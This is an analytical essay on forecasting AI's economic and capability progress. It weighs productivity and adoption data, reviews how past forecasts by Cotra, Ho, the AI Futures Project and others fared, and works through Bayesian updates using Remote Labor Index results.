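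The word "strong" is misleading here. For each indicator, the researchers simulate how it might have moved if it had only fluctuated normally around its 2010 level. A value above 80% of the simulations counts as mild evidence, and one above 95% as strong. An indicator that was already rising before 2019 and kept rising can therefore count as strong evidence. Both "strong" indicators, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in firms' fixed assets, followed this pattern. Even if nothing unusual were happening, two or three of the 12 indicators should pass the threshold for mild evidence by chance. The three indicators that directly measure growth in output and productivity show no break.

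This is good evidence that the United States wasn't in an AI-driven growth explosion by mid-2026. It's weak evidence about smaller gains, because productivity growth is noisy. If growth varies from year to year with a standard deviation of one percentage point, its average over *n* years has a standard error of 1/√n points. An extra half point of annual growth from AI would then take 16 years to reach two standard errors, while an extra point would take four years and two extra points would take one year.

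Comparing industries is a quicker test. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) grouped industries by their exposure to AI in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a US Federal Reserve note. Labour productivity seems to grow faster in highly exposed industries, such as finance and information, but the groups' trends already differed before AI, and the gap between them hasn't clearly widened. Soto and colleagues also point out that official statisticians often infer the output of services from revenue. If AI makes a law firm's work cheaper and the firm lowers its fees, the statistics may understate the gain.

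### Why effects trail capability

An agent that usually gets the work right may still make too many mistakes for a firm to use it unsupervised. The highest error rate a firm can tolerate is roughly the saving per task divided by the cost of a mistake. If an agent saves $5 on each refund request and a wrong decision costs $200, the firm loses money once the error rate exceeds 2.5%. If it saves $300 on each contract review and a missed clause costs $100,000, the limit is 0.3%. An improvement from 80% to 95% accuracy would be a large gain on a benchmark, but the remaining 5% error rate would still be too high for either task.

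Firms also can't shift the responsibility to the agent. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. A company can insure itself or limit what the agent may promise, but both take time to arrange, and insurers need a record of losses before they can set a price.

The remaining human work limits the gain even when the agent makes no mistakes. If AI automates a share *s* of a job's time and the rest takes as long as before, each unit of output needs only 1 − *s* of the old time. Output per worker can then rise by a factor of at most

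1 / (1 − s)

Checking lowers this limit. If checking takes a fraction *c* of the time the automated tasks used to take, the factor is 1 / (1 − s + cs). The last column of the table assumes *c* is a fifth.

| Share of the job's time automated | Output per worker, no checking | Output per worker, with checking |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 1.7 times |
| 80% | 5 times | 2.8 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 3.6 times |
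| 99% | 100 times | 4.8 times |

Going from 90% to 99% automation raises the limit on output tenfold if nobody has to check the work. With checking, it raises the limit by only about a third, and even full automation can't raise output more than fivefold. At 90%, a firm would therefore gain far more from ending the checks than from automating the remaining work. A model that flags its own doubtful cases could have a bigger economic effect than one that can do more kinds of task.

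Much of what remains depends on experience or dealing with people. The Banque de France and HEC economists had agents running Claude Opus 4.7 rate how well AI could perform 16,740 occupational skills, then lowered the ratings for tasks that need hard-won expertise or human contact. Clubic's *Les femmes occupent 63 % des postes les plus exposés à l'IA* reports that an accounting assistant scored about four times as exposed as a finance director, although both work at a computer equally often. These are a model's ratings rather than tests of performance, but they show why counting computer-based jobs is a poor way to estimate what firms can automate.

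If an agent helps programmers write code twice as fast but they wait just as long for the security review, customers won't get the product much sooner. To release the product sooner, the firm also has to change the review, which usually means changing who does what. Soto and colleagues suggest that such bottlenecks are one reason gains in single-task experiments haven't added up to faster growth.

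### The case for slow diffusion

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor make the best-known argument for a long delay. They expect AI to be as important as electricity or the internet, but its largest effects to take decades. New methods have to become products, people have to learn to use them, and organisations, laws and habits have to adapt. These steps happen at different speeds, and better models speed up only some of them. They expect adoption to be especially slow where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its predictions relied partly on what the doctor already knew.

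Electrification is their main historical comparison. Factory owners at first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor but kept the shafts and belts that carried power around the building, and they gained little. Productivity rose much later, after they had given each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work. This took decades, partly because it made sense only when a firm was ready to replace its buildings and retrain its workers.

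The *productivity J-curve*, an idea from the economists Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, explains why measured productivity can fall before it rises. Suppose a firm of 100 people assigns five of them to redesign its work around AI. The redesign is valuable, but national accounts mostly don't count it as output, so measured output per worker falls by 5%. When the five return to their usual work and the new process raises everyone's output by 10%, measured productivity jumps by 16%, from 95% to 110% of its original level. The statistics understate progress during the investment and overstate it afterwards. Flat productivity today is therefore consistent with either a failed technology or one in which firms are investing heavily.

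Current adoption data support only part of the slow-diffusion case, because firms have not been slow to start using AI. It has reached many workplaces within four years of ChatGPT's launch. A survey of about 7,000 firms by Genre and Parpais (2026) for the Banque de France found that two thirds of French firms with at least 20 employees were using generative AI by early 2026. The share was 64% among firms with 20 to 49 employees and 83% among those with at least 1,000. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports that surveys of American workers show different trends, with adoption heading towards 50% in two and declining in one.

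Most of this use is shallow, though, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. Only 31% of the French firms that use generative AI, or about a fifth of all the firms, said it had already made them more productive. If each of those firms had gained 5%, average productivity across all the firms would be just 1% higher. In S&P Global's surveys, only 22% of AI projects aim for a system that works without people, and 37% of the past year's AI initiatives were running and delivering value. Genre and Parpais conclude that firms' main problem is now using AI to make lasting improvements in how they work, rather than getting it.

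The electricity comparison is weaker when it comes to upgrades. A factory owner who installed electric motors in 1900 had to buy new ones to benefit from better designs. A firm that has already connected an agent to its records can switch to a better model in an afternoon, so the reorganisation it does today may bring larger benefits with each new release. The delay that Narayanan and Kapoor infer from history could therefore be right for a firm's first agent but much too long for later ones.

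### The case for fast diffusion

Dwarkesh Patel thinks that blaming slow adoption is mostly an excuse for AI's missing capabilities. In *Thoughts on AI progress* (2025), he argues that an AI as able as a person would spread through firms very quickly, because it would be easier to take on than a new employee. It could read all of a company's messages and documents within minutes, and a firm could copy a good one as often as it liked. Firms hire strangers all the time despite the risk, so Patel thinks that if they won't hire today's agents, it's because the agents can't yet do the job.

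On this view, a low adoption rate is evidence about the models as well as the firms. Surveys of what holds firms back partly support Patel. In S&P Global's data, 46% of respondents named the accuracy and quality of answers as a limitation, which better models can fix. But 51% named privacy and security, and 38% named the quality of their data. A smarter model doesn't settle who may legally see a customer's file. Banque de France's *An AI Adoption Gap Among French Firms?* (2026) shows that French firms have adopted AI less than their euro-area peers and that privacy worries are one of the obstacles.

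Trust hasn't risen with capability either. In S&P Global's surveys, the share of respondents who mostly or completely trusted other companies' AI models fell from 66% in 2023 to 46% in 2026, although the models had improved enormously. Firms may have learned about failures they hadn't anticipated, or they may now be trying harder tasks. The decline is evidence against any forecast in which firms hand over work as soon as benchmark results suggest they could. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* draws the same lesson from METR's record result for Claude Mythos Preview.

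AI might also do part of the installation. Agents can already rewrite old programs that would otherwise keep a firm from connecting its systems, which could remove months of delay. They are worse at finding out how a company actually works, as their results on FDE-GYM's simulated customer projects showed. So AI seems likely to shorten the technical part of adoption before the organisational part.

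A sudden jump is harder to dismiss, because adoption data that show little change can't rule it out. Many firms could stay in the "with checking" column for years while models improve, then drop the checks soon after the error rate falls below the limit for their work. A new company that designs its work around agents from the start could move sooner and take customers from older firms before they reorganise. But the limit differs from task to task, and firms would discover at different times that the error rate had fallen below it. That should spread the effect of a large jump in capability over several years in national statistics, even if it looks sudden in a single occupation.

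Narayanan and Kapoor have since narrowed the disagreement in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which they wrote with members of the *AI 2027* team. The paper accepts that most existing benchmarks will probably saturate soon. Both sides also agree that very strong AI, if companies built and deployed it in the near future, would not be a normal technology. The forecast of slow economic change therefore doesn't depend on benchmark scores staying low.

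### How much a capability result should matter

If slow adoption is what limits economic change, capability results should hardly move the forecast. Suppose a forecaster expects law firms to need ten years to reorganise around AI that already exists. Learning that the best agents met only 65% of Epoch's rubric gives her little reason to expect the change later, because the firms wouldn't have been ready for a better agent anyway. The jump to 41% on the Remote Labor Index also gives her little reason to expect it sooner. People often apply this reasoning only in the direction they favour, citing agents' failures as evidence for a distant date but answering that adoption will be slow regardless when agents succeed.

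A forecaster who agrees with Patel should react strongly to both results, because on that view firms are waiting for better agents. Most people will be somewhere between these positions, and the right position depends on the occupation. Within a few weeks, a firm can try out a customer service agent and withdraw it if it does badly, but a hospital that wants to let an agent prescribe drugs needs new rules, insurance and probably a change in the law.

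A model that made far fewer undetected errors, or learned a company's unwritten rules without help, would shorten the delay and make adoption more worthwhile. Evidence of either improvement deserves more weight in an economic forecast than a higher score on tasks with complete instructions.

Employment statistics that show little change, like the flat productivity figures that Apollo's economist cited, are weak evidence against later disruption if the forecaster expected a delay. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) finds that studies can't yet determine AI's total effect on employment, because too little time has passed and firms' adoption is still modest. But the employment figures are strong evidence against forecasts of mass unemployment by now.

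Forecasters can test the delay explanation more easily if they decide in advance what should change first. In the ADP data, the gap between exposed and less exposed jobs comes from reduced hiring and mainly affects people under 26, with faint signs up to age 34. If AI is starting to replace experienced staff, the gap should spread to workers in their forties, and dismissals should rise in exposed jobs. If firms are instead getting more work out of the same people, productivity should rise in finance, information and professional services before it rises elsewhere. If most large firms let agents work unchecked by 2029 and neither change has appeared, slow adoption will no longer be a good explanation for the lack of wider economic effects.

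## How earlier forecasts based on current limits turned out

It will take years to learn whether slow adoption explains today's employment and productivity figures, but we can already check some shorter-term forecasts about AI. Some forecasters assumed that AI wouldn't soon do what it couldn't do yet, while others extended a trend line. In predicting results on capability tests, those who reasoned from current limits generally did worse than those who extended trends, though people who chose the wrong trend line also made poor forecasts.

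### Cotra's time horizon forecast

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast the longest 50% time horizon that AI would reach on METR's software tasks by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, and she gave a 60% chance to the range from about 15 to 40 hours. The record at the time was about five hours, set by Claude Opus 4.5. Extending the trend since 2019 gave a little under 20 hours, and Cotra went a few hours higher because growth might have sped up.

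In February, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. The estimate was very uncertain, but of the 19 software tasks that METR expected to take a person more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least once and four reliably. Cotra no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress. In March she guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

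By November, recent models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If that means 40 hours, Cotra's January median was much too low, and the result was already at the top of her range. It is too early to judge her March guess. A horizon of 40 hours in September would reach about 80 hours by the end of December if it doubled every 3.6 months. The comparison is rough because Kinniment and colleagues used a different set of tasks.

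Cotra's January error came mostly from her choice of trend. A horizon of 5.3 hours in late November 2025 would reach 19 hours by the end of 2026 if it doubled every seven months, 43 hours if it doubled every 4.3 months, and 65 hours if it doubled every 3.6 months. Her median was close to the slowest of these. Her March guess was slightly above the fastest trend, which would take a horizon of 12 hours in early February to 96 hours by the end of the year. She had a reason to go above the trend, because the measured horizon could suddenly shoot up if agents can divide very long projects into short tasks. If the horizon is near 80 hours at the end of the year, her March guess will have been too high by a quarter, and her January median too low by a factor of more than three.

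Cotra also gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2026. With less than a month left, this looks very unlikely, because OpenAI still describes people as a core part of its research. That doesn't count against her forecast, since events with a 10% chance usually don't happen.

### Ho's three tasks

In February 2026, Anson Ho tried to have AI agents do three pieces of his work. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes what went wrong and gives his forecast for each.

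| Task | Result in February 2026 | Chance of success by the end of 2026 | Date with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild an interactive website for an economic model with over 40 parameters | A working site with wrong predictions and missing features | 10% | Late 2027 |
| Write an article from supplied survey data, with two rounds of comments | Readable, but with so many small errors that Ho preferred to start again | 5% | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
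| Copy a finished article from Google Docs to Epoch's website and its newsletter on Substack | The main text reached Substack, with invented footnotes | 10% | Mid-2028 |

Ho spent only 30 to 60 minutes on each task because he wanted to test AI as he normally used it. Better elicitation might have improved the results. An agent passes only if its work is good enough for him to use.

His reasons differed by task. For the website, he expected METR's time-horizon trend to reach about one day of work by December, and he thought the job would take someone who knew the economic model several days. For the article, he had no trend to extend, so he relied on judgment. He expected AI companies to put more effort into coding, which is worth more money and easier to grade. For the copying task, which takes him about two hours, he noted that time horizons for using a computer through its screen were 40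 to 100 times shorter than METR's main figures, though they were growing about as fast.

Ho's forecasts are not due until 31 December, but evidence since February already bears on them. The 10% for the website now looks too low on his own reasoning, because the measured horizon has reached a working week instead of a day. The 5% for the article still looks reasonable, since agents still struggled with work that needed judgment in Epoch's tests this autumn. In November thezvi also called AI "remarkably bad" at writing, though that is one reader's opinion. The copying task is harder to judge, because agents have become much better at using computers but one invented footnote is enough to fail.

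Even the final results will be weak evidence about Ho's skill as a forecaster. If the three outcomes were independent, his numbers would imply a 23% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.9), so one success would be only mildly surprising and three failures would be the most likely result. His forecasts for 2027 to 2029 will be more informative.

### The jump that a Scale AI researcher didn't expect

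In HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds* (2026), Udari Madhushani Sehwag, who worked on the Remote Labor Index at Scale AI, said, "I wouldn't expect to see a rapid jump." She said this before the summer results, probably around April, since the article gives 4.17% as the best score and she refers to six months of scores below 5%. By July the best score was around 16%, and by November it was 41%.

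Sehwag based her expectation on the flat scores since late 2025. The best score had risen by two thirds between October and February, from 2.5% to 4.17%, which is easy to miss when both numbers are so small. But the rise was only four projects out of 240, a poor basis for any trend. Extending it at the same proportional rate would have given about 8% in July and 13% in November, also far too low. Some of the later rise came from a better scaffold and larger budgets, which nobody could have predicted from a trend in the models.

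Her advice to employers was sounder than her forecast. She told them to use agents to speed up work that a person still reviews. That was sensible when agents had a 4% success rate, and it didn't depend on how long the rate would stay that low.

### The AI Futures Project changes its dates twice

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025. In its scenario, AI takes over coding and then AI research during 2027. That year was the *mode*, the single most likely year, though newspapers later treated it as the group's firm prediction. The authors' medians, the dates by which they gave a 50% chance, were later. The group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists them for two authors, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland. The medians below are for AI that at least matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The April 2026 medians are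 approximate because the group reported only that they had moved earlier by about a year and a half.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2029 | Mid-2033 |

In 2025, the dates moved later. Lifland's reasons included corrections to the group's forecasting model and evidence that AI tools can slow people down ("downlift"), such as METR's first trial with software developers. By November, Kokotajlo thought events were going somewhat more slowly than in the scenario. Malcolm Murray, an author of the *International AI Safety Report*, said many people had moved their dates later as they realised how uneven AI's performance was, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026).

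In April 2026 the group reversed direction and shortened its timelines. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts when an *automated coder* will arrive, meaning an AI so good that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The update cited METR's revised time horizons, three new models that continued the fast trend, and the rapid spread of coding agents. Claude Code was earning more than $2.5 billion a year by early February, nine months after its release.

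Kokotajlo changed his forecast partly because he revised his view of how good an automated coder has to be. He had thought it would need an 80% time horizon of three years of human work, but he lowered this to one year because Opus 4.6 impressed him. The new requirement is about 1.6 doublings lower, which at his estimate of four months per doubling brings the date forward by about six months without any change in the measured trend.

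Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two other ways to estimate the date. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The other uses *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, and assumes that the amount above 1 grows exponentially:

months until an automated coder = doubling time × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Here *u* is today's uplift, which Kokotajlo estimated in August at 2, and *U* is the uplift at which AI could replace the engineers, which he estimated at 20. He put the doubling time at five months. The uplift above 1 would have to grow 19-fold, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. If today's uplift were only 1.2, the growth would have to be 95-fold, and the date would be a year later. Kokotajlo thinks 1.2 is too low, partly because METR's trial left out people and tasks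 that would have benefited most.

All three methods gave similar dates, which made the authors somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same people chose the inputs for all three and acknowledge that they may have subconsciously favoured inputs that confirmed their views. They also compared *AI 2027* with what had actually happened and estimated that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. Its worst errors were about politics and public opinion: China hadn't merged its AI projects, and public concern about AI hadn't risen as predicted.

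The biggest change came on 10 November, after METR's study of AI research at Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took METR's rounded figure of a doubling in pace to mean that AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. That is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. All the authors now expect a *superhuman AI researcher* in 2027, defined as AI that a company would rather rely on alone than have the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given this an even chance of happening before 2029.

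They released the update in a hurry and warned that it might contain modelling errors. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Naam thinks the group's forecasts greatly overestimate the length of the tasks AI can complete in real research.

None of the dates has arrived, so it's too early to say which revision was mistaken, but the quick reversal is a reason for caution. Kokotajlo moved his median about two and a half years later over nine months, then reversed much of that change in the next three. A forecaster who adopted the group's dates in January would have had to move them earlier in April. Since August, the group's dates have been based on the assumption that AI develops as fast as is technically possible, so they aren't predictions of what will happen. Anyone who thinks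 governments or companies will slow development would expect later dates.

### What 421 forecasters expected of 2025

The AI Futures Project's dates will take years to check, but a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, can be scored now. It asked 421 people to predict the state of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median answers with the results:

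| Question | Value known at the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research (1 = human expert's score) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, using a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard maths | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
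| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

Two of the misses correspond to the two habits. The median forecast for Cybench was 20 points too low. Some respondents stressed how hard the test was instead of extrapolating from past scores, and others thought companies would avoid publishing evidence that their models could hack. On SWE-bench Verified, the median forecast was seven points too high, and some respondents argued that benchmark scores quickly approach the maximum once they start to climb.

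Four of the five benchmark forecasts were too low, but two of those were nearly exact. If forecasts were equally likely to be too high or too low, at least four out of five would be too low 19% of the time. The survey alone is therefore weak evidence that people underestimate AI's progress on tests.

The revenue forecast was too low by almost half, partly because the survey gave a figure for OpenAI from August 2024. The true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Tripling it, as many respondents might have done, gives $19.2 billion, which is still far below the result because revenue grew 4.8-fold.

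The respondents weren't typical of the public or of economists. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Those who expected this by 2030 and those who expected it later were about equally accurate in their one-year benchmark forecasts. That accuracy is therefore little help in judging whose long-term date is right, since people who agree on next year's scores can still disagree completely about what the scores mean for the economy.

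### Radiology and self-driving cars

The best-known forecasts that proved too early concern whole occupations. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. By 2025, US regulators had authorised hundreds of AI products for radiology, but hospitals were short of radiologists, and the Mayo Clinic employed about 55% more than in 2016. Many of the products look for one kind of abnormality or move urgent scans to the front of the queue. A radiologist has to notice anything wrong in the image, including problems the scan wasn't ordered to check for, and discuss the findings with the patient's other doctors.

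Self-driving cars also arrived later than predicted. In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin expected ordinary people to be using them within five years, and in 2019 Elon Musk promised more than a million Tesla robotaxis the next year. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, opened driverless rides to the public around Phoenix in 2020. In 2025 it was providing over 250,000 paid rides a week in several American cities, using a few thousand cars. The United States has more than 280 million motor vehicles, so people still do nearly all the driving.

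Slow adoption explains only part of the delay in self-driving cars and radiology AI, though people often describe both as cases in which AI was ready and society was slow. For most of the 2010s, self-driving cars couldn't handle rare situations safely enough to go without a driver, so Brin's forecast failed at first because the technology wasn't good enough. The years since 2020 are a better example of slow adoption, because Waymo has had to buy cars, win permission and test its system in each new city. Capability was also a limit in radiology, where good results on a single kind of scan led people to expect AI that could do the whole job. Anyone applying these cases to AI agents should therefore ask whether the agents can already do the whole job, including the rare and difficult parts.

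### Do errors depend on the target?

These cases suggest that forecasters tend to underestimate how fast AI capabilities will improve and overestimate how fast AI will be adopted. The evidence for the first claim is fairly good. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) collected predictions by several groups, including *superforecasters*, people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events.

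| Forecast | Made by | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| METR's 80% horizon at the end of 2026 | Most forecasters | 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open maths problem | Over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | About 2054 | 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help at the end of 2025 | Most forecasters | 4% | 5.7% |
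| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Older forecasts made the same error. In 2020, a detailed report by Cotra estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need and when companies could afford it. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that most of the report's assumptions held up, but that its central date for human-level AI, in the 2050s, now looks about twenty years too late.

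The second half of the rule fits the evidence badly. The forecasts in the last two rows of Todd's table, which cover use of AI and spending on it, were also too low. Even *AI 2027*, which people criticised as far too aggressive, predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. The forecasts that expected change too early were about AI replacing people. Firms can spend heavily on AI while keeping their staff, so forecasters should predict use and replacement separately.

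Radiology and driving are only two cases, so they can't show that forecasters usually predict replacement too early. In both jobs, a mistake can kill someone and regulators control who may do the work, which is less true of customer service and programming. The two cases are also famous because the predictions failed so visibly, and nobody has collected all the forecasts of job losses from the same years to see how many came true. For the economy as a whole, Todd notes that most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and they were right, but that doesn't settle who is right about 2030.

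There are more capability cases, but they are far from independent, since most cover the same two years and the same few companies. Todd attributes his early errors to the faster trend that began in 2024. He didn't know whether it would last, so he forecast a pace between the old and the new, much as Cotra did. If many forecasters did this, their errors on many tests reflect a single surprise. Todd had corrected for it by the end of 2025, and his later forecasts were more accurate. A forecaster who now adds a further correction for past underestimates could easily overshoot if growth slows.

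The heads of AI companies, who had the most reason to believe in fast progress, erred slightly in the other direction. Todd found that advances they expected within six months generally took six to 18 months. Their record supports shortening a very slow forecast of AI capabilities, but not shortening forecasts of when AI will replace accountants or nurses by the same amount.

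## Calculating how far a result should move a forecast

Bayes' rule, a formula from probability theory, gives the size of the change that a new result justifies. To use it, a forecaster needs to know how probable she thought each hypothesis was before the result, and how probable the result would be if each hypothesis were true. With two hypotheses, the simplest version uses odds:

odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

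The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the result under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. Suppose a forecaster gives even odds that AI will be able to do most office work unaided by 2030, and a new model is about to take a hard test. She gives the model a 60% chance of passing if AI is on course to meet that date and a 20% chance if it isn't. If the model passes, the likelihood ratio is 60% divided by 20%, or 3. Her odds go from 1:1 to 3:1, so her probability rises from 50% to 75%.

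Now suppose she had put the chance of a pass at 95% under one hypothesis and 90% under the other. The likelihood ratio would be 1.06, and a pass would raise her probability only to 51%, because even an impressive score can be very weak evidence if it was about equally likely under both hypotheses.

If the model fails the hard test, the chances of that result are 40% and 80%, so the likelihood ratio is one half and her probability falls to 33%. Before the test, she thought a pass was 40% likely overall (halfway between 60% and 20%). Her average probability afterwards is therefore 0.4 × 75% + 0.6 × 33%, which is 50%, where she started. If the numbers are consistent, the possible changes, weighted by their chances, always average zero. So a forecaster who expects scores to rise next year, and expects to bring her dates forward when they do, should bring them forward now.

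The likelihood ratio also depends on which views the forecaster is comparing. Epoch AI contrasts Eli Lifland, who expects human-level AI fairly soon, with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the start-up Mechanize, who has argued that it is decades away. They disagree more about what benchmark scores mean than about what future scores will be, so even a dramatic score has a likelihood ratio close to 1 between their views.

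### Starting forecasts from expert panels

A forecaster can take her starting probabilities from a published panel. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. They described three scenarios for what AI will be able to do by 2030, as cheaply and reliably as people do it today:

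- *slow*: AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day;
- *moderate*: AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days;
- *rapid*: AI surpasses all freelance software engineers, customer service agents and paralegals.

Each scenario also covers research, creative work and robots, so AI could match one scenario in software and another in robotics, and respondents had to judge the best overall match. On average, economists gave the slow scenario 38.6%, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14.0%. Superforecasters expected slightly slower progress, giving the slow scenario 45.0% and the rapid one 12.6%. The organisers invited 4,866 experts and 121 took part, so people with an unusual interest in the subject may be overrepresented.

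Small differences in wording can change what such numbers mean. The Forecasting Research Institute, which helped run this survey, also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). An early LEAP question asked what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, and the institute reported the answers as probabilities. But someone who is certain that 23% of panellists will choose "rapid" would answer 23% while giving that scenario almost no chance of being the most popular choice. Critics pointed this out and the institute revised its report, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

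A median can also mislead when it assumes the event will happen by a certain date. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a LEAP survey from April and May about when AI will outperform 90% of professionals at nearly all the non-physical tasks in every office occupation, for at most five times the cost. The experts' median date was 2050, assuming such AI arrives before 2100, which they thought 80% likely. Without that assumption, the date with a 50% chance is 62.5% of the way through their distribution (0.5 ÷ 0.8). They gave 2065 as the 75% point, so that date is probably in the late 2050s.

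### Two results from the Remote Labor Index

A hypothetical forecaster in autumn 2025 gives rapid progress 30%, moderate progress 40% and slow progress 30%, using the survey's definitions of those scenarios. She is more optimistic about AI than the economists, who gave rapid progress 14%. The Remote Labor Index then comes out with a best score of 2.5%, which rises to 15.8% by the following summer. The likelihoods in the table are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

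| | Fast | Medium | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting forecast | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Likelihood of a score under 3% in October 2025 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| **Forecast after the October score** | 21% | 40% | 39% |
| Likelihood of a score above 15% by summer 2026 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| **Forecast after the summer score** | 52% | 40% | 8% |
| Likelihood of the summer score if a better scaffold explains part of the rise | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
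| **Forecast after the summer score, allowing for the scaffold** | 38% | 42% | 20% |

With three hypotheses, she multiplies each probability by its likelihood and divides each product by the total. For the October score, the products are 15 (30 × 0.5), 28 and 27, which add up to 70. Dividing each by 70 gives 21%, 40% and 39%. She uses these as her starting probabilities for the summer score. Her likelihoods for the summer must take the low October score as given, since reaching 15% is harder from 2.5% than from 10%.

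The rise counts for much more than the low starting level. The October score was 1.8 times as likely under slow progress as under fast progress (0.9 ÷ 0.5), while the summer score was 12 times as likely under fast progress as under slow. Canceling the summer result would take more than four independent results like October's.

A low first score is weak evidence because models often score near the minimum on new benchmarks, so even a forecaster who believed in fast progress would have expected one. It also measures performance at only one moment, while the hypotheses differ on the pace of progress. A second score nine months later is direct evidence about that pace.

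The better scaffold weakens this evidence because it could have raised the score even if the models were improving slowly. The score's likelihood under slow progress therefore rises from 0.05 to 0.15. Its likelihood under fast progress falls from 0.6 to 0.5, but only the ratios between the three likelihoods affect the result. The summer score is now 3.3 times as likely under fast progress as under slow, down from 12 times.

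The truth is probably between the two versions. Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 with the same scaffold suggests it is the better model, but it also had the larger budget. The Center for AI Safety says it still plans to study more carefully how spending affects results. A forecaster who finds the two sets of likelihoods equally plausible can average them before applying Bayes' rule, which gives a probability of 44% for fast progress and 14% for slow progress.

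Whether to discount for the scaffold also depends on the date the forecast is about. Firms can use the better scaffold too, so a forecaster should count the whole rise when estimating what AI can do today, but less of it when forecasting 2030, because developers may not find another improvement of the same size every year.

The economists' forecasts need slightly different treatment because their survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026, when RLI scores were still below 5%. Many respondents may already have taken those low scores into account, so applying the October likelihoods could count the same evidence twice. Using only the summer likelihoods raises their probability of rapid progress from 14% to 38%, or to 26% after allowing for the scaffold.

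### Results that people expected

The likelihoods above imply that, after the October score, the forecaster gave only about a 25% chance to a score above 15% by summer. Traders on Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events, were much less surprised. In February 2026, when the best score was about 4%, traders in *What will be the best Remote Labor Index score by Dec 31* gave only a 6% chance that it would still be under 10% at the end of the year, and a 20% chance that it would be between 10% and 20%. If half of that 20% was for scores below 15%, they thought a score above 15% was about 84% likely.

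Bayes' rule puts a limit on what such a result can do. The new probability of a hypothesis is

P(hypothesis | result) = P(hypothesis) × P(result | hypothesis) / P(result)

A result can make a hypothesis at most 1/P(result) times as probable as before, because P(result | hypothesis) can't be more than 1. If the result was 84% likely, that limit is 1.19. A forecaster who gave fast progress 21% and agreed with the traders could have raised it to 25% at most, while the one in the table raised it to 52%. Both respond correctly to the same score, but the first had already expected most of the rise.

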